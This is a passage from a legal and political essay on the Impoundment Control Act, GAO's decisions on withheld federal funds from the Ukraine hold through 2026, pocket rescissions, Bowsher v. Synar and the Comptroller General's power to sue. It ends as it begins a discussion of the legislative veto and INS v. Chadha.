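The President may not withhold certain funds even for a day. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) explains that the last of the act's four opening disclaimers keeps the ICA from superseding any other law that requires the government to commit or pay out funds. If a statute orders an agency to distribute money by formula, a special message cannot excuse the agency from doing so.

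Money also goes unspent for ordinary reasons, such as late applications or a competition that takes longer than planned. GAO calls this a *programmatic delay* and does not treat it as an impoundment if the agency is taking reasonable steps to run the program and the cause of the delay is outside its control. The ICA sets no rate at which agencies must spend. GAO has worked out the limits of programmatic delay case by case in its decisions, and the executive has repeatedly relied on the idea.

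### The hold on aid to Ukraine

For fiscal year 2019 Congress gave the Defense Department $250 million to train and equip Ukraine's forces. The money was available until 30 September 2019. On 23 May the department certified that Ukraine had made the defense reforms Congress required and told Congress what it planned to buy.

On 25 July the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, blocked the money that remained. OMB releases appropriations to agencies through schedules called apportionments. In a footnote to the schedule for this money, it made the funds unavailable until 5 August "to allow for an interagency process to determine the best use of such funds". It then issued eight more schedules with similar footnotes. In the first three of the nine, OMB included an assurance that the pause would not keep the department from spending the money in time, but it left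 that sentence out from 20 August. It released the funds on 12 September, after holding about $214 million, and Congress then rescinded and reappropriated the money before it could expire.

OMB told GAO that none of this fell under the ICA because it was a programmatic delay. It argued that making policy is a basic part of carrying out a program, so a pause to settle policy is programmatic too. It also argued that if an agency may pause to check that spending meets the conditions in a statute, it may likewise pause to check that spending fits the President's policy.

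GAO's *Office of Management and Budget—Withholding of Ukraine Security Assistance* (2020) rejected OMB's defense. It classed the withholding as a deferral rather than a proposed rescission, because OMB had sent no message and each footnote gave a date for releasing the funds. But OMB had identified no contingency, saving or law that allowed the delay. Instead, it had given a policy reason, writing that it wanted to prevent spending "in a manner that could conflict with the President's foreign policy". The withholding was also not a programmatic delay, because nothing outside the program had held up the money. The department already had a spending plan, and OMB had stopped it from carrying the plan out.

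GAO wrote that OMB's assertions had "no basis in law" and addressed the analogy only briefly. The analogy fails because an agency that checks statutory conditions is enforcing terms Congress attached to the money, while one that checks the President's preferences is adding terms Congress did not enact.

OMB had also held some State Department military financing for Ukraine, but GAO could not tell whether this was an impoundment because State and OMB had given it so little information. The hold may have delayed $26.5 million for six days, and another $141.5 million may have waited while OMB considered a notice to Congress. GAO published the decision on 16 January 2020, as the Senate opened Trump's impeachment trial over the same affair. OMB had released the main sum four months earlier, so the decision could not free any of it.

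### Policy reviews and cancelled programs in 2025

Trump began his second term with orders to pause or review spending across much of the government, and GAO opened inquiries. Of the ten 2025 decisions in one list on GAO's site, four found a violation, four found none and two had mixed results. The list omits the decision on electric vehicle chargers, which found a violation.

In 2021 Congress appropriated $5 billion, in five yearly installments, to help states build electric vehicle chargers. By February 2025 every state had submitted its plans, and the Transportation Department had recorded commitments of about $527 million out of the $3.27 billion available. On 6 February the Federal Highway Administration cancelled its guidance, suspended every state's plan and barred new commitments until it issued new guidance and approved new plans. It kept paying for projects already under agreement.

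GAO's *U.S. Department of Transportation, Federal Highway Administration—Application of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) classified this as a deferral and concluded that no special message could have made it lawful, because the fourth disclaimer applied. The 2021 law requires the Secretary of Transportation to distribute the money by formula. States must submit plans, but GAO found nothing in the law that lets the Secretary reject a plan submitted on time. He can withhold money from a state that submits no plan. He can also withhold it from a state that does not carry out its plan, but only after giving notice, consulting the state and allowing it at least ninety days to act. A new administration that disliked the program could ask Congress to rescind the money or change the law.

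The evidence of intent was stronger at the Institute of Museum and Library Services, which had $294.8 million for the year. In March 2025 Trump ordered it to shrink to the minimum the law required. Its acting director later swore in court that it had ended about 1,200 competitive grants, leaving about 100, and that reinstating grants under a judge's order would cost $78.5 million for purposes "counter to the administration's priorities". The agency never answered GAO's letters, so GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services—Applicability of the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) relied on his statement, other court papers and public spending data. GAO excluded the $180 million for formula grants to states, which the fourth disclaimer protected, and calculated that about $21.5 million of the other $114.8 million, or 19 percent, would have remained in use. It acknowledged that the ICA contains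 no numerical threshold but did not think 19 percent looked like a reasonable attempt to carry out the appropriation.

Besides its Head Start finding, GAO concluded that the government had illegally withheld money for medical research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Washington Times (2025) reported that NIH cancelled more than 1,800 existing grants in a review meant to enforce Trump's orders on diversity programs and gender. GAO acknowledged that NIH could be described as checking its grants against a new administration's priorities. But it found that NIH had "eliminated obligations entirely by terminating grants it had already awarded", rather than simply delaying its commitments.

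GAO has accepted a pause for policy review, which seems to conflict with its Ukraine decision. In 2017 the Energy Department paused new awards from its advanced research agency to see whether they suited the first Trump administration. GAO found no violation. Officials approved awards on a rolling basis from May to September, tried to finish quickly, and released nearly all of the money. GAO therefore accepts a review for policy reasons if the agency means to spend the money afterward and does so. In the Ukraine case, the Defense Department had already finished planning when OMB stopped it from spending the money. Still, the boundary is less clear than GAO's 2020 language suggests, and an official who starts a review cannot be sure that GAO will accept it.

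GAO's findings on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) were mixed. In September 2025, GAO issued two decisions on FEMA grants, both titled *Department of Homeland Security–Application of the Impoundment Control Act*. It found violations in a food and shelter program and in a program that pays for services to migrants. It also found violations involving earlier years' money in grants for public warning systems. The food and shelter case was the simplest. The statute requires FEMA to award the whole appropriation to a national board within thirty days, and the board must pay it out within three months. FEMA had awarded all $117 million for 2024 as required. GAO found that in 2025 FEMA was withdrawing money from the programs covered by the decision on earlier years' money and had shown no plan to run them again.

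For ten other FEMA programs, including grants for firefighters, ports and city security, GAO found no violation in FEMA's handling of the 2025 money, which was generous given the delays. FEMA usually invites applications within a month or two of receiving its appropriation, but in 2025 it took more than four months. For several of the ten programs, Congress had set a deadline of sixty days, and FEMA missed it by more than two months. GAO concluded on 15 September that FEMA still had time to spend the money, but warned that some of it would expire in two weeks. As GAO applies the ICA, an agency can miss a statutory deadline without impounding funds.

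### Pauses and layoffs that GAO accepted

In January 2025 the Interior Department suspended payments under a program for large water recycling projects for thirty days, in response to the same wave of orders that stopped the charger program. GAO's *Department of the Interior—Applicability of the Impoundment Control Act* found that this was a permissible programmatic delay. It weighed the department's discretion under the statute, the purpose, length and timing of the pause, and the department's statement that it planned to use all the money in time. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO* adds that the department had missed no statutory deadline and had until November 2026 to run the program. The charger program's statute, by contrast, gave the Transportation Secretary almost no discretion, and the Transportation Department kept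 its pause in place.

Layoffs are harder to classify because they save money without anyone announcing a cut. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security laid off staff at three offices that handle civil rights complaints and oversee detention and immigration services, and GAO found no violation. Migrant Insider's *DHS Mass Layoffs Pass Legal Muster—But Other Trump Funding Blocks Don't* quotes GAO's reasoning that an agency may lay people off to save money if it offsets any net savings with other spending the appropriation allows. GAO considered only whether the department was using the money, not whether the offices could still do their work. An administration could therefore gut an office that Congress wanted without breaking the ICA, though it might break some other law.

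In October 2026 GAO applied the same reasoning and reached the opposite result. The Department of Health and Human Services had laid off the staff who managed grants at the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and the agency then awarded fewer grants. Congress had funded the grants through a lump sum, which lets officials choose among the activities it covers but does not let them leave the money unspent. In *Department of Health and Human Services—Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, GAO found that the department had withheld the money without sending Congress a message.

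GAO published two more decisions that day, 7 October. One concerned the Education Department, which had invited no new applications in 2025 for grants that provide child care on college campuses. Although the facts resemble those of the health research case, GAO's *U.S. Department of Education—Application of the Impoundment Control Act* found no violation. The money came from a lump sum for higher education that the department did not have to spend on child care, and public data showed that it was still committing money to the program at its usual rate. A congressional committee report had given directions for the program, but GAO held that such directions do not bind an agency unless Congress writes them into the appropriation. GAO, which is part of the legislative branch, thus gives a committee report no more legal force than the executive gave the 1973 House report on "hostilities".

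The last decision involved the largest sum. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had committed more than $1.5 billion to Community Change Grants under a 2022 law on climate and environmental justice. In early 2025 it decided to end the program, stopped paying the recipients and later terminated the grants. GAO's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency—Application of Impoundment Control Act* found two violations, one for withholding payments and one for ending the grants. Congress had meanwhile rescinded the wider program's uncommitted funds, but GAO still found violations because the President had sent Congress no message when the agency withheld the money.

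### Pocket rescissions

A President can get around the 45-day rule by proposing a rescission so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress's 45 days to consider it end, and then treating the expiry as a cancellation. Budget officials call this a pocket rescission.

On Friday 25 September 2026, Trump proposed cancelling about $810 million in 11 accounts, and OMB withheld the money through a new apportionment. The fiscal year ended five days later. Freking (2026) reported in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* that most of the cuts fell on health department programs for refugees and unaccompanied minors, and that the House was out of session until after the November election. Even if every calendar day had counted, Congress's 45 days to consider the proposal would have run until 9 November, 40 days after the money was due to expire.

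| Message | Days left in the fiscal year | Earliest end of the 45 days | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | 119 | 18 July | Congress passed a rescission bill |
| 28 August 2025, for $4.9 billion in foreign aid | 33 | 12 October | The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the money at issue, about $4 billion |
| 25 September 2026, for about $810 million in mostly domestic programs | 5 | 9 November | GAO objected on 29 September; states and others sued |

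The August 2025 message was the first pocket rescission in nearly fifty years. GAO had concluded in 2018 that the ICA forbids them, and it repeated this in 2025 and 2026. *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) starts from the act's text, which requires that money the President proposes to rescind be made available unless Congress completes a bill rescinding it. Expired money cannot be made available. GAO also relied on the act's history, Supreme Court precedent and the Constitution's procedure for making law, under which a President cannot repeal a statute by waiting for the money to expire.

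The White House answers that the act does not expressly prohibit the practice, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). The text gives this argument some support, since the duty to release the money seems to arise only when the 45 days are over, and Congress put an end-of-year limit on deferrals but not on rescissions. The second point is stronger, but a deferral needs that limit because it has no other, while a rescission proposal already has the 45 days. On the White House's reading, a President whose proposal Congress ignores must spend the money if he sent it in June but can cancel it if he waited until September. It is hard to believe that Congress intended this when it wrote the act in 1974.

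On GAO's reading, a President who wants to give Congress its full 45 days must propose a rescission by mid-August at the latest, and earlier if Congress takes a long recess or the agency needs time to spend the money. Representative Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has proposed making OMB release funds at least ninety days before they expire, which would mean by the beginning of July. *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*, a log by the Substack writer fedbudgetguy, records that a Senate attempt to ban pocket rescissions permanently failed in January 2026. Senators who think the ICA already forbids the practice could have voted either way, so the failed ban is not clear evidence that the practice is legal now, though the White House might cite it as such.

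The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Its 2025 order let the administration keep withholding funds because the ICA probably did not allow that particular lawsuit and because of the possible harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs. The Court added that the order was not a final ruling on the merits.

### Does GAO misread the act?

The executive makes three independent claims about impoundment. It says that GAO misreads the ICA, that an appropriation limits what the President may spend without obliging him to spend it, and that the ICA is unconstitutional.

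OMB (2025) gave the fullest reply on the statute in June 2025, when it disputed GAO's charger decision. It described the suspension as a temporary pause while the Transportation Department rewrote its guidance to match the new administration's policies. Under the ICA, the question is whether the department had that much discretion, and the text of the charger law supports GAO's position.

OMB had a stronger objection to a second finding in the same decision. GAO had concluded that the department broke a separate law on recording obligations by recording its commitments when states signed project agreements, instead of each year when the money became available. OMB complained that GAO had "blindsided" the department by never asking for its views on this. The department had followed its usual practice for highway grants, and the charger law states that the money "shall be administered as if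 apportioned" under the highway statutes. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *GAO Ruling on NEVI Impoundment Could Upend Approvals* (2025), the decision appeared to make the department's handling of all its formula grants illegal, going back decades. GAO tried to confine its reasoning to chargers by citing features of that program such as the Secretary's power to take money back. Anyone who finds this unconvincing can still accept the impoundment finding, which depends on whether the money had to go to the states and not on how the department kept its accounts.

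Vought attacks GAO's motives, writing after the September 2026 review that it makes its legal assessments "based on whether Democrats are in the White House". His best example would be June 2021, when GAO cleared President Joe Biden's pause in building the border wall as a programmatic delay, although Biden had campaigned against the wall. GAO accepted that officials were carrying out environmental reviews and consultations required before building could continue. Critics may reasonably ask whether GAO would have been as patient with Trump, though it was patient with him over the research awards of 2017 and, in 2025, over the water projects, the layoffs and ten FEMA programs. Some of its findings also rest on one side's evidence because agencies refused to provide theirs. GAO puts the burden of justifying a withholding on the executive, so an agency that does not answer will usually lose.

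### Is an appropriation only a ceiling?

The claim that an appropriation sets only a ceiling is partly right. An agency that does the job for less need not spend what is left, and the ICA recognizes savings and efficiency. Some statutes also let officials choose whether to spend at all. The harder case is when Congress has provided money for a purpose the President would rather not pursue.

The Supreme Court considered a similar dispute in *Train v. City of New York* (1975). In 1972 Congress had overridden President Richard Nixon's veto of a clean water law that authorized sewage grants "not to exceed" $5 billion for the first year and $6 billion for the second. Nixon told the EPA to allot no more than $2 billion and $3 billion. The government relied on the words "not to exceed", which clearly set a ceiling. The Court still held that the agency had to allot the full amounts, and no justice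 dissented.

In *Train*, the Court decided only what one statute required, not whether a President has a constitutional power to impound. A different law could still set only a ceiling on spending. But the ICA now applies across the government, and it requires the President to release money that he has failed to persuade Congress to rescind. So even if an appropriation sets only a ceiling, a President who treats it as optional needs authority under the ICA or a reason why the ICA does not bind him.

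### Is the ICA unconstitutional?

The remaining argument is the constitutional claim, which Vought has pressed. The administration has to rely on it more than on the others. In February 2026 an OMB spokeswoman said that "none of our executive authorities to control spending were compromised" by dozens of new restrictions in that year's spending laws, according to a New York Times report in the same Substack log.

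Supporters of the claim argue that deciding whether and when to spend is part of the executive power that the Constitution gives the President. They cite Thomas Jefferson, who told Congress in 1803 that he had left $50,000 for gunboats unspent because tension on the Mississippi had eased, and later presidents who also declined to spend. The executive also argues from past practice in war powers disputes, and both arguments are weak in a similar way because the precedents may show only what Congress allowed. The gunboat law, for example, authorized Jefferson to build up to fifteen boats but did not require him to build any.

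The executive's lawyers have rejected the claim that presidents have a general power to impound. In 1969 William Rehnquist, then head of OLC and later Chief Justice, concluded that neither reason nor precedent supported a general presidential power to decline to spend. In July 1988, under Reagan, OLC found no textual source in the Constitution for an inherent power to impound and thought the weight of authority was against one when Congress had directed the spending. On this view, the duty to execute the laws cannot include a freedom not to execute them. OLC can abandon its opinions, but these carry extra weight because the office's job includes defending presidential power.

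GAO relies on *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the President cancel individual items of spending after signing them. The Court held that he cannot amend or repeal parts of statutes on his own, even with Congress's permission, so it would be strange if he could get the same result without it. The executive can reply that the Court distinguished cancelling a provision from the traditional practice of declining to spend, but the Court was discussing laws in which Congress had granted that discretion. In Jackson's terms, the power of a President who impounds against the ICA is at its "lowest ebb", and he would need exclusive power over the money to prevail.

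Such a power is easiest to imagine in defense and foreign affairs, which Rehnquist set aside in 1969 as a very different question. That exception might help a President defend the Ukraine hold or the 2025 cancellation of foreign aid, though the Constitution gives Congress power over military funding too. It would barely help defend Trump's attempt to cancel funds in September 2026, which included money for housing counseling, migrant students and minority-owned businesses.

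## Why GAO decisions do not bind the executive

The Trump administration dismisses GAO's findings because it says a legislative agency has no authority over the executive (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). It is mostly right about the findings' legal force. An official who illegally withholds money has a duty to release it, but that duty comes from the ICA and the appropriation, and GAO's opinion adds nothing to it. This is largely because of a 1986 Supreme Court case about GAO's head, the Comptroller General, whom the President appoints but cannot remove.

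### An officer only Congress can remove

Congress created GAO in 1921 and gave it auditing powers that had belonged to Treasury officials. The President nominates the Comptroller General, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a single fifteen-year term. Congress can remove the Comptroller General by impeachment or by joint resolution. It can use a joint resolution only if the Comptroller General is permanently disabled, has been inefficient or neglected the job, has committed wrongdoing in office, or is guilty of a felony or an act of moral turpitude (Goldsmith 2026, *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?*).

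President Woodrow Wilson vetoed an earlier version of the Budget and Accounting Act in 1920 because it let Congress remove the Comptroller General by concurrent resolution, without the President's approval. The 1921 law instead allowed removal by joint resolution, which the President can veto. Congress has never used this removal power.

### *Bowsher v. Synar*

The Gramm-Rudman law of 1985 set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the maximum, automatic cuts followed:

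1. The directors of OMB and the Congressional Budget Office, Congress's forecasting agency, estimated the deficit, calculated the cuts for each program and sent a joint report to the Comptroller General.
2. The Comptroller General reviewed their work, reached his own conclusions and reported them to the President.
3. The President had to order exactly the cuts in that report.
4. Congress had a short time to reduce the deficit in some other way. If it did not, the order took effect.

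Representative Mike Synar, an Oklahoma Democrat who had voted against the law, sued, and so did a union of federal employees whose retired members stood to lose a cost-of-living increase. That loss was enough for the Supreme Court to hear the case, so it did not decide whether Synar could have sued alone. In July 1986 the Court ruled seven to two that the Comptroller General's role under the law was unconstitutional.

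Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for five justices, began with the power of removal. An officer has to worry about whoever can dismiss him, so if Congress can dismiss an officer who carries out the laws, it in effect controls how he does so. The Constitution gives Congress no such role, and Burger wrote that "Congress cannot grant to an officer under its control what it does not possess." He thought the limited grounds for removal were not enough protection, because Congress could stretch words like "inefficiency" and "neglect of duty" to cover an officer who had merely displeased it.

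In Bowsher v. Synar, Chief Justice Burger found that the Comptroller General was executing the law under Gramm-Rudman. The Act required him to interpret its terms, judge the economic facts and set the budget cuts, which the President then had to carry out.

Justice Byron White's dissent makes the strong practical point that removing the Comptroller General by joint resolution over a veto is harder than removing him by impeachment, which Congress can use against any officer. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, while impeachment takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate. It is difficult to see how a removal power so awkward, unused in 65 years, could have made him subservient to Congress. Justice Harry Blackmun would have struck down the removal provision and kept the deficit law. The majority refused, partly because Gramm-Rudman included a fallback in case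 a court rejected the Comptroller General's role. Under the fallback, the cuts needed a joint resolution, which Congress passed that summer.

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, reached the majority's result without relying on Congress's power to remove the Comptroller General. He thought the Comptroller General's work for Congress made him its agent, and that Congress must pass a law to make national policy and cannot do so through an agent.

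In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Court struck down the Comptroller General's power to give the President orders, but it did not bar GAO from investigating, auditing, reporting or publishing legal opinions. Ten years earlier, in *Buckley v. Valeo*, it had accepted that officers under Congress's control may gather information, since congressional committees do the same. GAO's impoundment decisions are well within what *Buckley* allows as long as they remain opinions.

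### The test of the contract protests

Bid protests are a harder case because a complaint to GAO can stop the executive from acting. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest to GAO that the agency broke the procurement rules. Under a 1984 law, a timely protest generally freezes the contract while GAO considers it, now for up to 100 days. The agency's head of procurement can override the freeze for urgent and compelling reasons. After its review, GAO recommends a remedy.

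Reagan signed the law but objected to this part of it. OLC concluded that the freeze was unconstitutional, and OMB told agencies not to comply. Ameron, a company that had lost an Army Corps of Engineers contract, sued, and the House Judiciary Committee threatened to cut off funding for the Attorney General's office. The administration agreed to comply in 1985 but kept litigating.

The Third Circuit ruled against the government twice in *Ameron*, the second time after *Bowsher*. The judges reasoned that Congress itself had imposed the freeze by statute and that the Comptroller General had little influence over its length. The agency could override the freeze and did not have to accept his recommendation. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 1988. The Supreme Court took up *Ameron*, but the parties ended the case before it ruled.

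Congress can attach a legal consequence to a GAO proceeding if the executive can override that consequence. Agencies nearly always follow the recommendations anyway, and one that does not must report its refusal. The same design would be less useful against impoundment. Congress could require the release of withheld money whenever GAO finds a violation, but OMB would probably override the release if it could. If it could not, the law would look much like Gramm-Rudman.

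### Settling accounts

GAO's oldest power, settling the government's accounts, appears to bind the executive. By statute, the balance the Comptroller General certifies is still "conclusive on the executive branch". If he finds that a payment was illegal, he can refuse to credit it, and someone may owe the Treasury the money.

Certifying officers, who vouch that payments are correct and legal, are personally liable for improper payments, however large. They can ask the Comptroller General for a decision before they pay, and the Comptroller General can excuse an officer who acted in good faith or could not have discovered the error. Because they might have to repay a grant from their own salaries, they have good reason to care about GAO's opinion.

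In 1969 Comptroller General Elmer Staats tried to use this power against the Philadelphia Plan, a policy of President Richard Nixon's Labor Department that required bidders on federally funded construction to set goals for hiring minority workers. Staats concluded that the plan violated the Civil Rights Act and warned that he would not approve payments under it. Attorney General John Mitchell concluded that it was lawful and told agencies to follow his opinion. The Senate passed a spending bill rider backing Staats, but the House rejected it. In 1971 a federal appeals court upheld the plan.

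OLC has since narrowed GAO's role further. Its settled view is that GAO's opinions are often useful on spending law but do not bind executive agencies. In 1991, relying on *Bowsher*, it concluded that the Comptroller General cannot constitutionally excuse executive officials from liability, because doing so is an exercise of executive power. The Attorney General, also an executive official, brings the suit to collect if an officer refuses to pay. A certifying officer who follows OLC over GAO therefore runs little risk under the same administration, and perhaps some risk under the next.

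Liability is even less effective against impoundment, because it applies to improper payments. An official who illegally refuses to pay has not certified a payment and therefore owes nothing, and the Impoundment Control Act imposes no penalty.

### The power to sue

GAO cannot order the executive to release impounded funds, but section 687 of title 2 of the U.S. Code lets the Comptroller General ask a court to do so.

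The process usually begins when the Comptroller General reports a withholding that the President did not. The ICA treats this report as if it were the President's special message, so for a proposed rescission it starts the 45-day count. If the money should be available and still is not, the Comptroller General files a statement with the Speaker of the House and the president of the Senate explaining the planned suit. He must then wait 25 days of continuous congressional session before suing in the federal district court in Washington, where he may use lawyers he chooses instead of the Justice Department's. The court may order any agency or official to release the money.

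The waiting period makes GAO's power to sue nearly useless against a pocket rescission. If GAO had filed its statement on the day of Trump's September 2026 message, it could not have sued before 20 October, almost three weeks after the money expired. Courts can sometimes keep expiring money available, but generally only if the suit is filed before the money lapses.

A Comptroller General has sued under section 687 only once. The Nixon administration suspended a program of subsidized mortgages for lower-income home buyers in January 1973, and President Gerald Ford's administration continued to withhold about $264 million. Ford reported the withholding as a deferral. Comptroller General Staats considered it a rescission, which Congress had not approved, because the authority to use the money would expire before the deferral ended. In April 1975 he sued Ford, OMB director James Lynn and the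 housing secretary in *Staats v. Lynn*. The Justice Department argued that an officer of Congress could not sue the executive. That autumn the administration revived the program and the parties dropped the case, so no judge ruled on the objection.

The suit probably helped free the money, though the timing doesn't prove it. Later Comptrollers General could threaten to sue again, a tactic that had worked once, but they risked a court deciding the legal question against them.

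### Whether a suit would survive *Bowsher*

*Bowsher* made it harder to argue that the Comptroller General may sue to enforce a statute. In *Buckley* the Court had held that officers chosen by congressional leaders could not sue to enforce election law, because the Constitution entrusts law enforcement to the President. The President chooses the Comptroller General, but after *Bowsher* the obstacle is that Congress can remove that officer. A government lawyer would cite both cases to argue that an officer whom Congress can remove may not sue to enforce a statute, because such a suit is execution of the law.

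There are decent answers to the constitutional objections to the Comptroller General's suits under the Impoundment Control Act. The suits at issue in *Buckley* would have been against private citizens, whereas the Comptroller General sues the executive to protect Congress's own power over spending. He also cannot order anyone to act, since a judge decides the case. This point is strongest under Stevens's reasoning in *Bowsher*, because an officer who files a complaint does not make policy for the nation. And because the Act has no fallback provision like the one in Gramm-Rudman, a court that found a conflict would have to choose which provision to strike down. It might follow Blackmun and strike down the 1921 provision that lets Congress remove the Comptroller General.

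Winning the right to sue could lead to GAO losing its independence. If suing is executive power and Congress can no longer remove the Comptroller General by resolution, the executive would argue that the President must have the power to remove that official, as the Supreme Court held for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020.

A judge might also avoid these questions by finding that the Comptroller General has suffered no injury that a court can remedy. Judge John Bates did so in 2002, when he dismissed Comptroller General David Walker's suit against Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy task force. Walker did not appeal. Section 687 would help because it authorizes suits more explicitly than the law Walker relied on, but the outcome is uncertain enough that a careful litigant would hesitate.

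The administration has taken two positions that are hard to reconcile. In the 2025 foreign aid case, it argued that aid groups could not sue because Congress had left enforcement of the ICA to the Comptroller General, and the Supreme Court provisionally agreed. The administration also holds that the Comptroller General has no authority over the executive. If both positions are right, nobody can enforce the act in court. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026) describes the suits over the 2026 pocket rescission, in which states and others are testing the first position.

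### GAO's hesitation

GAO has been cautious about suing. In February 2025 Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, told a House committee that GAO might have to go to court, and that "when I go there, I want to win", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. He said that if money stayed withheld after GAO found an impoundment, "we have to go to court". The statute allows the Comptroller General to sue but does not require it. That summer, after GAO's third finding of a violation, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that a suit remained a "last resort".

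Goldsmith writes that by the autumn of 2026 members of both parties were pressing GAO to sue. GAO had still not sued when Trump chose a new Comptroller General, who alone would decide whether to do so.

### The nomination of Eric Ueland

On 16 November 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the deputy director for management at OMB, to succeed Gene Dodaro as comptroller general, the head of GAO. Dodaro's term had ended in December 2025. If the Senate confirms Ueland, he could serve until 2041.

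The way Ueland was chosen was also disputed. Under a 1980 law, whenever the office of comptroller general is vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties must recommend at least three people to the President. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak 2026) describes earlier selections. In 1981 the commission voted for eight names, and Reagan chose one of them, Charles Bowsher, later a party in *Bowsher v. Synar*. In the 1990s the two parties could not agree and sent separate lists, but Walker was on both, and on President Bill Clinton's own. Before Dodaro's appointment, the members interviewed about twenty candidates over two years and again sent two lists.

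In 2026 the commission never met. Republican staff of the Senate committee that handles the nomination asked some Democratic offices for names on a Wednesday afternoon and gave them until eight the next morning. Rand Paul, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had sent separate lists last time too. He is right about the lists, but in earlier rounds the members had first met and interviewed candidates. Congressional leaders passed over a law written to protect Congress, which complicates the view that these disputes are only between Congress and the President.

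The larger worry is that Ueland would be judging his own office, OMB, where he has also been doing the controller's job since September 2025, Krawzak reports. Goldsmith notes that a Comptroller General controls GAO's impoundment decisions and legal priorities, and that GAO will not sue under the ICA if he does not want it to. In written answers to senators in 2025, Ueland supported "restoring impoundment authority". Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said Ueland "just parroted the president's opposition to the law" when asked at his hearing about enforcing the ICA (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). In a letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that the staff could go on doing rigorous work while "losing the credibility that makes it useful to Congress".

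This last concern may be the most serious because GAO's findings do not bind the executive. Senators, judges and reporters pay attention to GAO because they think it would reach the same answer under either party. If they stopped thinking so, its findings would lose much of their value as evidence, including findings of no violation.

Ueland told senators he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey" and said he had hardly discussed the job with Vought, his boss, as Heckman and Newhouse (2026) reported in *'I'm not here as a plant.'* His experience in Congress includes years as chief of staff to a Senate majority leader and as Republican staff director of the Senate Budget Committee. Goldsmith, who opposes the choice, calls him "nominally qualified" and concedes that some senators may sincerely believe the ICA is unconstitutional. John Curtis, a Utah Republican who had worried that the nomination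 was too partisan, changed his mind after Ueland promised independence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought's Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO's 'Independence'* (2026). That promise is weak protection, since breaking it is not among the grounds for removing a Comptroller General.

The committee approved Ueland on 1 December by eight votes to seven, along party lines. But *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman 2026) reported that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, blocked Senate leaders from confirming Ueland in a single vote with a group of other nominees. Tillis objected that the commission process had been abandoned and suggested that Ueland might have won confirmation if leaders had followed it, according to *GAO Watchdog*, a commentary by Nick Anderson (2026) published on 5 December. The leaders left Ueland out of the group, and the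 majority leader, John Thune, acknowledged that a separate vote would be hard to schedule.

The nomination was still pending on that date. If the Senate does not vote before this Congress ends in early January, the nomination will normally go back to Trump, who would then need the new Democratic majority to confirm anyone. Heckman (2026) reported in *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised a bipartisan selection. Until the Senate confirms someone, Orice Williams Brown, the acting Comptroller General, decides whether to sue.

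## The legislative veto and the 2026 resolution to end the Iran war

The Comptroller General can only advise or sue, but Congress once had a more direct way to stop the executive, the *legislative veto*. Under this arrangement, a statute gives an official a power but lets Congress, or sometimes one chamber, cancel particular uses of it with a resolution that never goes to the President. Congress included legislative vetoes in both the War Powers Resolution and the Impoundment Control Act (ICA). In 1983 the Supreme Court held a legislative veto in an immigration law unconstitutional. Whether Congress legally ended the Iran war in June 2026 depends largely on how broadly that ruling applies.

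### Why Congress reserved a veto

The legislative veto dates from the Depression. In 1929 President Herbert Hoover asked Congress for authority to reorganize the government and suggested that Congress keep the power to revise what he did. Congress agreed in 1932. Presidents later submitted 115 reorganization plans under such laws, and Congress blocked 23 of them. By 1975 Congress had put 295 veto provisions into 196 statutes. The arrangement usually suited both sides, since presidents got broader powers than Congress would have given them unconditionally, and Congress could reverse decisions it disliked.

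The War Powers Resolution involved no such bargain, because Congress enacted it over Richard Nixon's veto. Section 5(c) covers American forces in hostilities abroad without a declaration of war or specific statutory authorization. It requires the President to remove them if Congress directs him to by concurrent resolution, which does not go to him for signature or veto. Congress intended this to let ordinary majorities stop a war. It can pass such a resolution at any time, regardless of the 60-day clock. Section 7 gave a committee fifteen days to report the resolution and the chamber three more days to vote.

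Some members doubted even then that a concurrent resolution could bind a President. Representative Lester Wolff, a cosponsor, answered in the floor debate that "the Constitution is binding and the president is bound by the Constitution".

In the ICA a year later, Congress compromised. The House had wanted every impoundment to stand unless one chamber disapproved it. The final act required a new law for a rescission, which cancels money permanently, but kept the one-chamber veto for deferrals, which only delay spending. The House committee preferred a veto because agencies hold money back hundreds of times a year for routine reasons, too often for Congress to approve each case. It also argued that both chambers had already passed the appropriation, so requiring their approval again would make them "reconfirm what they have already decided". A President could therefore defer money even over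 a policy disagreement, but either chamber could make him release it.

### *INS v. Chadha*

Jagdish Chadha, who was born in Kenya and held a British passport, came to the United States as a student in 1966 and stayed after his visa expired in 1972. He conceded that the government could deport him but asked it to suspend his deportation. The law allowed this for people of good character who had lived in the country for seven years and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in June 1974, and the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) reported the suspension to Congress. Under the statute, if either chamber passed a resolution against the suspension, the Attorney General "shall thereupon deport such alien".

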